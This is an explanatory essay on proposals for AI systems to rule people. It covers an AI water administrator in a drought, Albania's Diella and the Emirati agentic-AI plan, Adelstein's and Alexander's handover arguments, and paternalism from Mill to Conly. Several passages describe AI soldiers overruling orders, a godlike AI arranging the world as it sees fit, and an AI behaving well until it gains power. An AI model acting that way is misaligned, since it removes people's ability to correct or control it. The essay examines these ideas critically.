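# Paternalistic and Utilitarian Rule by AI Systems: Welfare, Autonomy and Consent in Argument and in Fiction

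## What it means for an AI system to govern people for a collective target

An AI ruler is an AI system whose decisions bind a population, whether or not people agree with them. Some writers propose giving AI systems this power over at least some public matters, and science fiction has imagined the results for decades. The usual justification is a collective target, which is a goal for a whole population, such as the survival of the species, a limit on emissions, a savings figure or the greatest total welfare. Most disputes about AI rulers start with the question of who gives up what to reach the target, because the target sets only a total.

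Governments already leave many smaller decisions to software. In *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, Panagopoulou (2025) writes that automated systems play a significant role in government decisions and that it is hard to imagine managing a complex society without them. For her, the open question is how far the practice should go.

### A town in a drought

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, the reservoir has stopped filling. An AI administrator rations the water, and its target is to make the reserve last until the rains. One hundred residents have high medical needs. Some of them run dialysis machines at home, which clean the blood and use a lot of water.

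The administrator can measure the reservoir's level and the flow through each household's meter. It also has a weather forecast with a known margin of error and a clinic register that lists the 100 patients. It cannot observe what people do with water after it passes the meter, or how thirsty or frightened they are, and it will miss a sick resident whose illness no doctor has recorded. It can order a daily ration for each person, a larger one for patients, and a ban on uses such as watering gardens. It can enforce these orders with a valve on every supply pipe, which closes when a household reaches its limit, and with fines added to the water bill. It has no police under its command and cannot bring in water from elsewhere.

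Write R for the usable litres in the reservoir and D for the number of days until rain. Let m be the daily ration of each patient and g the daily ration of each of the other 900 residents. If nothing flows in and nothing leaks or evaporates, the reserve lasts as long as

D × (100m + 900g) ≤ R.

Many pairs of m and g satisfy this. When the town is using all the water it can, giving every patient another nine litres a day means giving every other resident one litre a day less, and the inequality holds before and after the change. So the target doesn't determine how to divide the water. D is also unknown. An administrator that plans for late rain makes everybody go short now to guard against a worse shortage later, and hydrology can't determine how much the town should give up now for that protection.

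### Advising, administering and ruling

An AI system can play three roles in such a town, and they differ in who settles the questions that the target leaves open.

A system that *advises* proposes values for m and g to the town council, which may adopt, change or ignore them. A system that *administers* applies a rule that people have made. For example, the council might decide that everyone gets the same basic ration and that patients get whatever their doctors certify on top, and the software calculates the litres and operates the valves. It may do this thousands of times without a human watching, but the council wrote the rule and can rewrite it. A system that *rules* picks m and g itself, its choice binds the residents, and no official can overturn it. Giving AI systems this kind of final say over important public decisions is a handover (some authors write "handoff"). A handover can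 be limited to one area, such as water, and the system still rules in that area.

In practice the borders are unclear in two places. A council that approves every recommendation within minutes, because no member can check the forecast, is the decision-maker in little more than title. An instruction can also be so vague that carrying it out amounts to making the rule. If the council tells the system only to "share the water fairly", the system does nearly all of the deciding. To place a real system on this scale, it helps to ask who can change its decisions, whether those people have the time and information to do so, and who is accountable for the result. Official titles are a poor guide, as the best-known case shows.

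### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, presented a software avatar named Diella as a member of his new cabinet. Diella had started in January as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal, where it had helped issue 36,600 digital documents, according to official figures in Brussels Signal (2025). Rama promised public tenders "100 per cent free of corruption" and said the ministries would gradually give up responsibility for choosing the winners. If Albania had carried this out and no official could have overturned an award, Diella would have become an AI ruler over public procurement.

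The official record gives Diella a much smaller role. On the Albanian Government's list of the cabinet, Rama "assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual ministry. Journalists disagree about which decree contains this clause. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* places it in the decree of 12 September that named Rama prime minister, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) in the cabinet decree of 15 September, and Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* in a decree of 19 September. In all three accounts, a human holds the responsibility. DW adds that Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person, which is hard to reconcile with the avatar's claim to be "constitutional" in a video that Rama showed to parliament. A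 month after the launch, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real part in any decision, and an IT specialist it interviewed called the system "just a chatbot".

The procurement work Albania plans for Diella is closer to advice. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes a system that will help draft the terms of a tender, specify who may bid, set price limits and check that the paperwork is complete. A human procurement expert will review its recommendations at each stage before they become official.

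In September 2026, Rama told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had not created Diella to transfer sovereignty from people to machines, and that no machine carries democratic legitimacy. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) also reports his demand that every decision with public effect still have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person whom people can hold to account. A head of government has obvious reasons to talk this way, but the decree and the reporting also indicate that Diella's role is limited to advice and some clerical administration.

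The case also illustrates the danger that people could corrupt a digital system by influencing those who configure it, whether or not an AI system rules. In a speech published by the Albanian Government, Rama argued that digital services remove the gatekeeper, since "it is extraordinarily difficult to bribe a server". But in September 2026, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* reported that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation for an alleged scheme to rig tenders. The allegation is unproven. Mesazhi's *Rama* reports that he made a related point at the United Nations, where he said the greater risk was an AI that perfectly obeys the wrong person.

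### The Emirati plan

In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a plan to move half of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI means systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. The official text, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, seems to describe both ruling and advising. It gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making", but it also quotes the Sheikh calling AI an "executive partner to support decisions".

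The implementing framework of May 2026 is more informative than either phrase. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* records that each ministry forms a team under its own minister to set targets and the indicators for judging the change. The first phase covers services to citizens, residents and businesses, along with general public services, and the government will train 80,000 employees. This describes administration on a very large scale, with people in charge. Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026) reported that in June the minister responsible, Mohammad Al Gergawi, repeated the goal of 50 per cent in two years. But according to TradeArabia's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*, he also spoke of using agentic AI in the *design* of services, policies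 and procedures, which goes beyond administering them. An AI system that designs policies is still advising as long as a minister must adopt them, but it begins to rule if adoption becomes automatic.

The government does not give an AI agent the final say over a rule in either cabinet text, but it also does not specify there which individual decisions an official must confirm or how a resident could contest one. It is somewhat worrying that the government will assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt the new systems, because this gives them a reason to let the agents' decisions stand without much checking. The 50 per cent target measures how much of its work the government moves to AI, not how well people in the Emirates live.

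### Power, authority and consent

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024), a philosophical paper about AI systems that seize power, distinguishes two things that people ordinarily call "power". *Power-over* is the ability to get other people to do what they would not otherwise do. *Power-to* is a person's capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, above all to build a flourishing life. The drought administrator has power-over because it controls the valves. Its cap on water use reduces power-to for a resident whose garden dies, but may protect it for another whose dialysis machine needs the water.

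Having power over people does not always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides on training and positions with the team's consent and for the players' benefit. He calls power over people domination when it is illegitimate. Following an idea that goes back to the political philosopher Philip Pettit, he counts the ability to interfere at will as enough for domination, even if it is never used. This sense of domination matters most for AI rulers, since a resident whose valve has never closed may still be dominated. Bales uses *disenfranchisement* for humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A town that hands over its water is nowhere near that, but enough such handovers could lead there without any AI system seizing anything.

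Authority is the right to rule. If the administrator has it, residents have a duty to keep to their rations because the administrator set them, not just because the valve will close. A hacker who took control of the valves would have the same power but no authority. One possible source of authority is consent, a person's free and informed agreement to what another does to them. There are several kinds of consent, and they carry different weight. A person has autonomy when they run their own life by their own judgement. A resident who votes for rationing exercises autonomy, even though the vote leaves her with less water and fewer options.

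### Welfare and utilitarianism

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers usually distinguish three accounts of what it consists in:

- On the pleasure account, a life goes well to the extent that it contains enjoyment and is free of suffering.
- On the preference account, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what he or she wants.
- On the objective-list account, it goes well to the extent that it contains certain goods, such as health, knowledge and friendship, whether or not the person wants them.

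Suppose an old man pours half his drinking water on the roses his late wife planted. If he most wants to keep them alive, this is a gain on the preference account. It is probably a loss on an objective list with health near the top, and on the pleasure account it depends on how he feels. The water meter shows the same number of litres in every case. An administrator ordered to maximise welfare therefore needs an account of welfare before its measurements are of any use, and someone has to choose that account.

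Utilitarianism is the view that the right act or policy is the one that produces the greatest total welfare. It requires aggregation, which means combining different people's gains and losses into one score used to rank policies. Not every collective target is utilitarian. The target "The reserve must last until the rains" does not refer to welfare, and equal rations could meet it as well as rations chosen to maximize total welfare.

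### Four reasons for overriding a person

Whatever its target, an AI ruler will sometimes stop people from doing what they have chosen to do. It might have any of four reasons:

- *The person's own good.* The administrator bars the old man from watering his roses because he may collapse from thirst. This is paternalism, and its defenders disagree about whether it may override a choice that is informed and voluntary.
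- *Other people's good.* It closes the valve of a family that is filling a swimming pool, because the water comes out of everyone's reserve.
- *The enforcement of morality.* It forbids a fountain that runs on water unfit for any other use. Nobody loses a drop, but a display of that sort during a drought is, on this view, indecent.
- *What the person would want on reflection.* A woman begs for more water on the hottest afternoon of the year, and the administrator refuses, on the ground that she would endorse the limit if she thought about it calmly.

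Acting for a person's own good can differ from acting on what the person would want on reflection, though the two are easy to confuse. The standard in the woman's case is her own considered judgement, which may not favour her health. If the old man would still choose the roses after careful thought, acting on his reflective wishes means choosing the roses, even though they may not be for his own good.

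Each reason also needs a different reply. The family with the pool could show that their water comes from a private tank. The owner of the fountain has to dispute a moral claim. The woman can reflect and say that she still disagrees.

The phrase "for the good of humanity" hides these differences, because "humanity" can mean each human being, everyone else, a standard of decent conduct, or what people would want if they were wiser. For example, suppose a resident objects to her water ration, and the administrator replies that her neighbours need the water. She answers that she only wants to use her own ration on her garden, which takes nothing from anybody. The administrator then says that she will damage her health. When she says she knows the risk and accepts it, the administrator tells her that she would not accept it if she really thought it through. She gives a good reply to each reason,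 but the administrator can keep changing the reason and never give her the water.

Some of the slide is honest confusion, because a single order can have more than one reason. When the administrator cuts g to make the reserve last longer, the resident who loses a litre today would otherwise have had nothing next month, so the cut serves her as well as her neighbours. When the administrator cuts g by a litre to raise m by nine, the litre goes to the patients. Their need may well justify the cut, but it would be false to tell her that it is for her own good.

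## Should the most competent decision-maker rule?

A resident who gets an honest reason for her ration can still ask why the administrator, and not the council or the town, gets to set it. The usual answer is that it would decide better than they would. In steps, the argument is:

1. *Competence.* AI systems will make better public decisions than people do.
2. *Authority.* The quality of a ruler's decisions is what gives it the right to rule.
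3. So AI systems should have the right to rule.

The competence premise alone gives good reason to want an AI adviser, because a council can follow good advice and still keep the right to refuse it. The argument for AI rule also needs the authority premise.

### From Plato to Bartlett

Plato argued in the *Republic*, in the fourth century BC, that philosophers should rule because they are the most competent to do so. He compares a city to a ship whose owner is strong but rather deaf and short-sighted. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned navigation, and they call the one real navigator a stargazer. Plato holds that ruling, like navigation, is a skill, and that it rests on knowledge of the good. He evidently thought that cleverness alone would not make a ruler safe. His philosopher-rulers study for years, spend fifteen more in lesser posts and take full charge at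 fifty. They own no private property, so they have less to gain from office.

A common objection to the ship comparison is that the passengers choose the port and the navigator only knows how to reach it. Plato would reply that the philosopher also knows which port is worth reaching. Anyone who wants AI systems to rule, and not just to carry out goals people have chosen, needs to argue that the systems also know which goals are worth pursuing.

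In *The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence*, Steven James Bartlett (2016) proposes that a computer rule instead of a philosopher. Most people can hold between five and nine unrelated items in mind at once, and he doubts that anyone so limited can grasp a world of some 196 countries. Each generation has to learn the same things again. People also have vested interests, poor control over their emotions and what he calls "political obsession", a taste for belonging to a side and watching elections as a contest. He expects AI systems to be free of these limitations and to learn faster. When a motorist dies in a collision with a wrong-way driver, hardly any other driver learns from it, but a network of autonomous cars can pass the lesson to every car.

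Bartlett is much better on human failings than on those of machines. He admits that government by AI will have shortcomings nobody can foresee, and that people might instead overcome their limits by their own efforts. His point about memory compares a computer with one unaided person, but a government has ministries, archives and computers of its own. Some of his evidence, a ranking of American presidents by IQ, comes from an internet hoax. More importantly, he deliberately sets aside the debate about what good government is, so even if he is right about competence, he has not argued that it gives anyone a right to rule.

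### Adelstein's reflective AIs

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (June 2026), Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that AI systems should take over most high-stakes decisions. He expects them to make these decisions with more virtue, intellect and speed than people do.

On virtue, he argues that evolution shaped people without any moral aim, while developers can train an AI system to be compassionate and honest, with no obvious upper limit. He thinks current models are already nicer and more reflective than people. He suspects he would prefer the decisions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to those of most presidents if it were coherent enough to be president. On intellect, he has in mind problems such as dividing up the resources of space without wasting them in a race. On speed, he expects some threats to develop faster than any human can decide how to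 respond.

By "reflective" he means that the systems weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result. He fears an AI that locks in the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century, since nobody would want any earlier society to have locked in its own. His AI rulers would pursue moral truths if there are any. Otherwise, they would act like a parliament of moral theories, with seats in proportion to the number of people who would hold each theory after ideal reflection. In his example, half the seats go to the view that total welfare is what counts, 30 per cent to a view that sees no moral reason to create extra happy people, and 20 per cent to one that counts a new life as good only if its welfare is above a certain level.

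Adelstein sets six conditions for handover:

- *Alignment.* There is strong evidence that the AI has no hidden aims. The evidence could come from good behaviour in important situations where it had the option to misbehave, or from methods that let researchers read its motives from its inner workings.
- *Philosophical aptitude.* It wants to find moral truths and sometimes holds moral views that no people hold. Surveys of professional philosophers and purpose-built benchmarks could test this.
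- *No lock-in.* It will revise its values in response to evidence and has no wish to make its present ones permanent.
- *Coherence.* Its preferences are stable and change only for good reasons. He says today's models fail here.
- *Intelligence.* It is clever enough for the decisions in question. People should turn over most decisions only once it shows "immense cognitive superiority".
- *Testing.* It has done well at lower stakes, such as running a company, and there has been a period in which people made most high-stakes decisions in consultation with AI.

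He would prefer that people give up power gradually, by granting political rights to digital minds, meaning AI systems with experiences and interests of their own. Digital minds could become so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions by ordinary voting. He thinks this process would still include some deliberate steps, such as giving AI systems control of the legal system, and people could check the conditions at those points.

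### Alexander's five proposals

In October 2026 Scott Alexander defended a more cautious position on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He distinguishes handover from "successionism", the belief that AI systems should replace humans or override their interests. He rejects successionism, but thinks people may serve their own interests best by putting aligned AI systems (ones that reliably have the aims people meant them to have) in control. He takes a liberal view of the state as a service provider. He argues that cities will use robots to collect rubbish if robots do it more safely than people, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. He describes five possible forms of handover, from weakest to strongest.

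*Kemalist AI* is about control of the army. A would-be tyrant today needs workers to keep the economy going and soldiers to obey, and either group can refuse. Once AI systems replace both, whoever commands the military AI can take over. Alexander considers requiring the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve every order together, but those few people could then form an oligarchy. He also considers having 51 per cent of voters approve each order with private cryptographic keys, but he thinks nobody is likely to implement this. He proposes aligning the AI soldiers to democracy itself and not to any person or group. People would still make the laws, but the soldiers would have the final say on whether an order is democratic. The name presumably refers to the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic. The precedent offers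 little reassurance, because that army also overthrew elected governments.

In *President Claude*, Alexander supposes that a constitutional amendment lets an AI run for office. He imagines a 2028 ballot with four well-known American politicians and a perfectly aligned "Claude 10", which is smarter than they are, cannot lie, has no desires of its own and holds opinions closer to the reader's than any rival's. He asks whether the reader would vote for it, and objects to the habit of assuming that such a candidate must secretly be monstrous.

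In the *Parliament of Angels*, every voter has an AI delegate. A voter might train it by writing essays, filling in a questionnaire, or naming a favourite pundit and listing the points of disagreement. The delegate votes as the voter would if they had better information and thousands of hours to negotiate, and the voter can overrule it. Alexander proposes this to fix the weaknesses of direct democracy. He complains that in California, interest groups hide subsidies for themselves at the bottom of attractively named ballot measures.

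Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists *Night Watchman* as the fourth proposal. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state does little beyond protecting people from violence, theft and fraud, so the name suggests an AI that keeps order and leaves the rest to people.

The fifth is *God*. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the central passage. Alexander supposes that people have built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned. He would then rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's, and suggests asking it to "arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo reads this as the version Alexander favours.

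### Older versions, and a comparison

The physicist Max Tegmark had already imagined something close to Alexander's *God* in *Life 3.0* (2017). In his "benevolent dictator" scenario, a single superintelligent AI runs the Earth, everybody knows it, and most people approve. It has ended poverty and disease and divided the planet into sectors for different tastes, such as learning, art, religion and pleasure. Each sector has local rules, and people can move between sectors. Universal rules forbid harming others, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence, and the AI enforces them through constant surveillance. People are comfortable, but some miss having a part in shaping their society.

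In 2023, when the podcaster Joe Rogan raised the idea of an AI president, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a centralised system similar to the Parliament of Angels. It would talk to every person, learn how each one weighs the trade-offs, and optimise for their collective preferences. The historian Jill Lepore's essay *The Artificial State* (2024) can be read as a reply to such schemes. She describes a politics that already depends on privately owned digital systems, in which citizens have become sources of data and targets for tested messages. A system that collected everyone's preferences directly would take this further. It would also treat those preferences as settled, although people often work out what they want on a public matter by arguing about it.

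| Proposal | Scope | Aim | Consent | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Whether the army obeys an order | Preserve democracy | People elect the government, but do not vote on the soldiers' refusals | Poor: the soldiers could resist a change |
| President Claude | One elected office | Serve the American people and the world | An election | The next election, if the president allows it |
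| Parliament of Angels | Legislation | Each voter's own views, better informed | Each voter instructs a delegate | Good: voters can overrule their delegates |
| God | Everything | Whatever the AI judges best | "We" are satisfied that it is aligned | Only if the AI agrees |
| Adelstein's reflective AIs | Most high-stakes decisions | Moral truth, or a compromise between moral theories | Votes for digital minds, deals, or gradual acceptance | A legal way back, if handover comes early |
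| Benevolent dictator | Everything | A good life for people of different tastes | People choose a sector but not the ruler | None: the AI forbids rivals |

Alexander's order from weak to strong mostly follows how many decisions the AIs cover, not how easily people can reverse them. The Parliament of Angels covers far more decisions than Kemalist AI, but a voter can take back a vote, while nobody can easily dismiss an army that refuses to go. The delegates are close to advisers as long as voters sometimes overrule them, but they become rulers if nobody has time to check them.

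### Checking a ruler that knows more than its subjects

People can often verify a skill they do not have. Nobody needs to play chess like Magnus Carlsen to see that he wins. In the drought town, residents can compare the administrator's rain forecasts with the weather, and after a few droughts they will know roughly how far to trust them. They have no such test for how it divides the water. If it gives each patient nine litres more and everyone else one litre less, no later event will show whether eight would have been right.

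Adelstein's case depends heavily on moral judgements of this sort. One reader asked an AI system to criticise his essay and posted the result in the comments on the site of Forethought, the research organisation that hosted him. The AI's main objection was that philosophers disagree about population ethics (the ethics of how many people there should be, and how well off), so they cannot write a test that would confirm an AI had solved it. Another reader doubted that a system with no body and no fear of extinction could grasp what is at stake in moral choices. Adelstein answered that he claims only that people should hand over control if they have guarantees on this point. That is a fair answer, but it makes his conclusion much less useful, because getting the guarantees is the hard part.

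In an interview with Fin Moorhouse for Forethought, Adelstein discussed having AI systems design tests of philosophical skill for other AI systems, and having developers train several models to weigh evidence by different rules to see whether they reach the same conclusions. Moorhouse doubted that AI systems can evaluate themselves well enough for this. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if they learned from much the same text, since they may share the same mistakes.

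The interview also covered the risk that people will select against moral conclusions that strike them as weird. If they do, they will probably end up with a system that repeats what they already believe, without the moral insight they handed over decisions to get. If they accept weird conclusions, they need another way to tell a discovery from an error. The only obvious way is to follow the argument themselves, but by assumption the best arguments are too hard for them to follow.

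Verifying an AI's values is a separate problem, because an AI that wanted power would have good reason to behave well until it got it. Adelstein's condition on alignment is meant for this case. He is confident that the evidence will come, and jokes that in 500 years people will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead. But survival up to a given date only shows that the AI has not turned on people yet, so it can't establish when handing over power becomes safe.

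Even a ruler with excellent values might not keep them. One commenter on Forethought's site argued that states and companies can rewrite an AI's entire character, so whoever gains the access to do so controls every institution the AI runs. Adelstein replied that an AI controlled by a giant corporation would presumably not be virtuous. The commenter answered that a company could build a virtuous AI to encourage handover, then seize control of it. The commenter's argument seems stronger to me, since all six of Adelstein's conditions describe the AI at handover and none restricts who can alter it later.

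As a fallback, Adelstein proposes dividing power among several AI systems. If the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all had to agree on a plan, no single company could use its model to promote its own interests. He would have human and AI investigators watch for collusion.

A human veto is the more obvious safeguard, and he rejects it as a permanent arrangement. Giving a beginner a veto over Carlsen's moves, he says, would not improve them. Whether the comparison carries over depends on the size of the mistakes. Suppose the AI makes a bad decision with probability p. People block a share c of its bad decisions and, by mistake, a share f of its good ones. If a bad decision costs L and a good one gains G, the veto is worth having when

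p × c × L > (1 − p) × f × G.

Suppose the AI is wrong in one of every hundred decisions, and people with a veto block only 30 per cent of its bad decisions and 5 per cent of its good ones. The veto is still worthwhile if a bad decision does more than about 16 times as much harm as a good one does good. Most administrative decisions won't meet that threshold, but one that could end in catastrophe easily might. Adelstein, however, expects people to resist the AI's most important moral corrections more than any others, because they have already made the changes they found easy. If he is right, people will block good decisions most often when those decisions would do the most good, and the veto will do more harm than the example suggests.

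### Why being right might not make anyone the boss

Even if the AI passed every test, the political philosopher David Estlund would say that it had no right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he accepts that some people may know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. A dietitian, for example, knows what her neighbour should eat but has no right to order him to eat it.

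Estlund holds that authority over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Residents who cannot tell whether the administrator is wise therefore have a reasonable ground for refusing to obey it, so the difficulty of checking a superior AI counts against the authority premise as well as the competence premise. Estlund still thinks results matter. He rejects governing by coin toss, even though it would be fair to everyone, because democracy should tend to produce better decisions than chance.

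Defenders of AI rule can strengthen the authority premise with an idea from Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz argues that an authority is normally legitimate over a person if following its orders would help her act on the reasons she already has better than relying on her own judgement would. A resident who wants the patients to survive, but doesn't know how much water her neighbours are using, may do best to follow the administrator's ration. Raz makes an exception for matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Much of the disagreement about AI rulers is over which matters this exception covers.

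Philosophers who value democracy only for its results, such as Richard Arneson, would keep the exception small in politics. Others, such as Thomas Christiano, think that voting is a way of publicly treating people as equals when their interests and judgements conflict, and that better decisions cannot replace this. Adelstein leans towards Arneson's side, though he says only that it is plausible. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes the opposite side in a statement reproduced in *Being Against Handoverism*. He writes that advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it produces better or faster decisions, and that even if they were right, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He applies the same argument "word for word" to government by AI, though he accepts that AI systems may drive cars or design drugs.

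Adelstein answers objections of this kind by citing exceptions to direct popular control. Citizens elect representatives to decide for them, they do not let children vote, and nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments scientists develop. These cases give his argument only limited support. Voters choose their representatives and can dismiss them, and scientists who develop a treatment do not force anyone to take it. The ban on children voting is the closest match, because it does exclude people for lack of competence, but children get the vote when they grow up, while adults under a permanently superior AI would remain excluded.

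Alexander's comparison with rubbish collection has a similar weakness. A city can judge a collection service because somebody has already decided what the service is for. Legislators make that kind of decision, so replacing them with machines is a bigger step than automating a task.

His elected AI president is less vulnerable to Estlund's objection. Claude is the boss because it won the election. Its competence was a reason to vote for it, and the vote gave it authority, so this version does not need the authority premise. This defence does not work for *God*, where the only approval comes from an unspecified "we". Teslo asks where most of humanity gives its consent, and she also doubts that anyone could establish the AI's benevolence.

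Adelstein's proposal to give digital minds the vote also avoids the authority premise, but does so by appealing to equality. He argues that if digital minds have interests of their own, excluding them would disenfranchise far more beings than including them would. This argument would apply just as well to digital minds of ordinary intelligence. It depends on the disputed claim that digital minds can exist. The proposal also invites abuse because, as a commenter on Forethought's site pointed out, anyone rich enough to produce digital minds in bulk could produce voters who share their interests. Adelstein also offers a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system and AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the universe. He adds that the stakes may be large enough to outweigh any loss of democracy.

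Some people expect handover without thinking that AI systems have earned it. Adelstein believes that humans will probably lose control of most important decisions in the long run, so the choice is between kinds of handover. *Being Against Handoverism* is more pessimistic. It argues that the alternatives are either worse or too unstable to last, and that the only way to avoid both handover and something equally bad is not to build superintelligent AI. Such forecasts may be a reason to prepare for AI rulers or to stop building them, but they cannot give those rulers authority, just as control of the valves would not give a hacker authority.

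## Paternalistic rule for people's own good

Protecting a resident from herself is paternalism. A ruler with the right to ration water so that the reserve lasts would still need a separate justification for paternalism, because the ruler cannot claim that somebody else will suffer if it leaves her alone.

### What counts as paternalism

In the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions. A ruler, or anyone else, acts paternalistically towards a person if:

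- it interferes with her liberty or autonomy;
- it does so without her consent;
- its only reason is the belief that this will improve her welfare, keep it from falling, or otherwise serve her interests or values.

Soft paternalism interferes only with choices that are uninformed or not voluntary, while hard paternalism also overrides informed, voluntary ones. Dworkin also distinguishes correcting a person's means from correcting their ends. A seat-belt law corrects the means of a driver who wants to be safe but doesn't bother to buckle up, but it overrides the ends of one who prefers comfort to safety.

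The standard example of soft paternalism comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto a bridge that an officer knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says the officer may seize him and turn him back, since the man does not want to fall into the river. The officer interferes without consent and for the man's own good, but only because the man doesn't know of the danger. If he hears the warning and still wants to cross, Mill would let him go.

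Mill adds that when a bridge might collapse but is not certain to, only the person himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him and do no more. This limit matters for any ruler that relies on forecasts, including an AI system, which will rarely be certain. If the system estimated a 20 per cent chance that the bridge would collapse today, Mill's rule would justify only a warning.

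*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) describes a similar dilemma for robot designers, who must decide whether a machine should refuse a command that endangers a user who accepts the risk. According to the paper, the case for refusing is clearer when the danger falls on nearby workers, because they cannot consent to the risk as the user can.

Now suppose the drought town lets residents transfer litres from their own ration to another household's meter, and a healthy woman named Ines sends nearly all of hers to a neighbour. The administrator can refuse the transfer. Whether the refusal is paternalistic, and in what way, depends on her situation and on the administrator's reason:

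- Ines misread the form and gave away ten times as much as she intended. Refusing is soft paternalism, as at the bridge.
- She intended the amount, wants to stay well and has read the warning, but assumes that dehydration happens to other people. Refusing corrects her means. Whether it is soft or hard depends on whether a choice distorted by optimism still counts as informed.
- She knows she will probably fall ill, and cares more about saving her neighbour's orchard. Refusing overrides her ends, and it is hard paternalism.
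- If she collapses, she will take the clinic's last bed. Refusing for this reason is not paternalism, because it protects another patient.

In the first three versions, the refusal also stops the neighbour from receiving water he wants. Dworkin calls paternalism "impure" when it restricts more people than it protects.

The administrator sees the same transfer in every version, so it would have to question Ines or watch her to tell the versions apart. A ruler that wants to practise only soft paternalism therefore needs to know much more about people than one that only divides up a reservoir.

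### Mill's two arguments

Mill held that society may use force on a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. He had two main arguments against forcing people for their own good, and a well-informed AI affects them very differently.

One of Mill's objections to paternalism is that even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and has the most at stake. Officials have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false or may not fit her case. So when they interfere in purely personal matters, they will probably get it wrong.

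An AI system with Ines's medical records and the histories of thousands of similar people might predict better than she can how she will feel after two days with hardly any water. It also wouldn't have to apply one presumption to everybody. This weakens Mill's argument considerably on questions about which means will work, but less on questions about ends. Better predictions cannot show that Ines is mistaken in thinking the orchard is worth an illness, because that is a value judgment.

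Mill's other argument is that choosing for oneself is part of a good life. People develop judgement and self-control by using them. He concedes that someone might be "guided in some good path" and kept from harm without making any choices, but questions how much such a person would be worth as a human being. He imagines machines in human form that build houses, try court cases and say prayers, and thinks it would be a considerable loss to replace even the people of his own day with them. He says a person's own way of life is best "because it is his own mode". This argument applies even to an AI ruler that chose perfectly for Ines, because she would not have made the choices herself.

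The argument supports valuing the act of choosing, but not above everything else. Refusing one transfer still leaves Ines thousands of other choices, and she would have none if she were left to die. The argument is therefore strongest against a ruler that intervenes all the time.

Mill was a utilitarian, which complicates the argument. If choosing is part of a good life, an AI that maximised welfare competently would take this into account and might leave people alone most of the time. But they would still be dominated, in the sense that Bales takes from Pettit, because their freedom would depend on the ruler's calculation that it was good for them, and the ruler could redo that calculation at any time.

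### Conly's case for coercion

Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2013) is the best-known modern defence of coercive paternalism. She starts from psychological research on systematic errors in judgement. People give too much weight to the present, assume that bad things happen to others, and misjudge probabilities. She argues that they therefore often choose means that defeat their own ends, and that education does too little to correct this. If a smoker wants a long and healthy life, society does him a favour by making cigarettes unavailable. She sets four conditions for such a law:

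- The activity really does conflict with people's own long-term ends.
- The law will work.
- Its benefits are greater than its costs, including the distress and resentment it causes.
- It is the most efficient way to prevent the activity.

Conly wants to correct people's means and leave their ends alone, so her conditions would not let the administrator stop Ines from saving the orchard if saving it is what she cares about most. In practice, laws are less precise. A ban on cigarettes also applies to the smoker who has thought it over and prefers the pleasure to the extra years of life. Conly's argument works only if most people have similar ends, which is plausible for health but much less so for religion, dangerous sports or having children.

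AI could also make her conditions much easier to meet. The state leaves many foolish choices alone because policing them would cost too much and annoy people. An AI that controlled a valve on every pipe could enforce its rules almost for free. As enforcement gets cheaper, her third condition permits more interventions, until people's resentment is the only thing left to weigh against the benefits. And if the ruler measures resentment by counting complaints, it will mistake people who have stopped complaining for people who are content.

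C. S. Lewis thought that benevolent rule has no natural stopping point. Tim Worstall, writing for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes Lewis's remark that "those who torment us for our own good will torment us without end". Lewis reasoned that a robber baron may eventually have enough, while a benevolent tyrant acts with the approval of his own conscience. Worstall concludes that the powers AI creates should go to people who want money instead of people who want to rule. That doesn't follow, because a company can make money by managing people's lives in great detail. Lewis's worry still applies to an AI ruler meant to improve each person's welfare, since there is nearly always something left to improve.

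### Is paternalism an insult?

Some philosophers object to paternalism even when it succeeds. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argues that a state which makes people buy insurance for their own good is in effect telling them they are too stupid to run their lives. In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Jonathan Quong defines an act as paternalistic if it aims at someone's good and rests on a negative judgement about her ability to look after it herself. He thinks such an act treats her as less than an equal.

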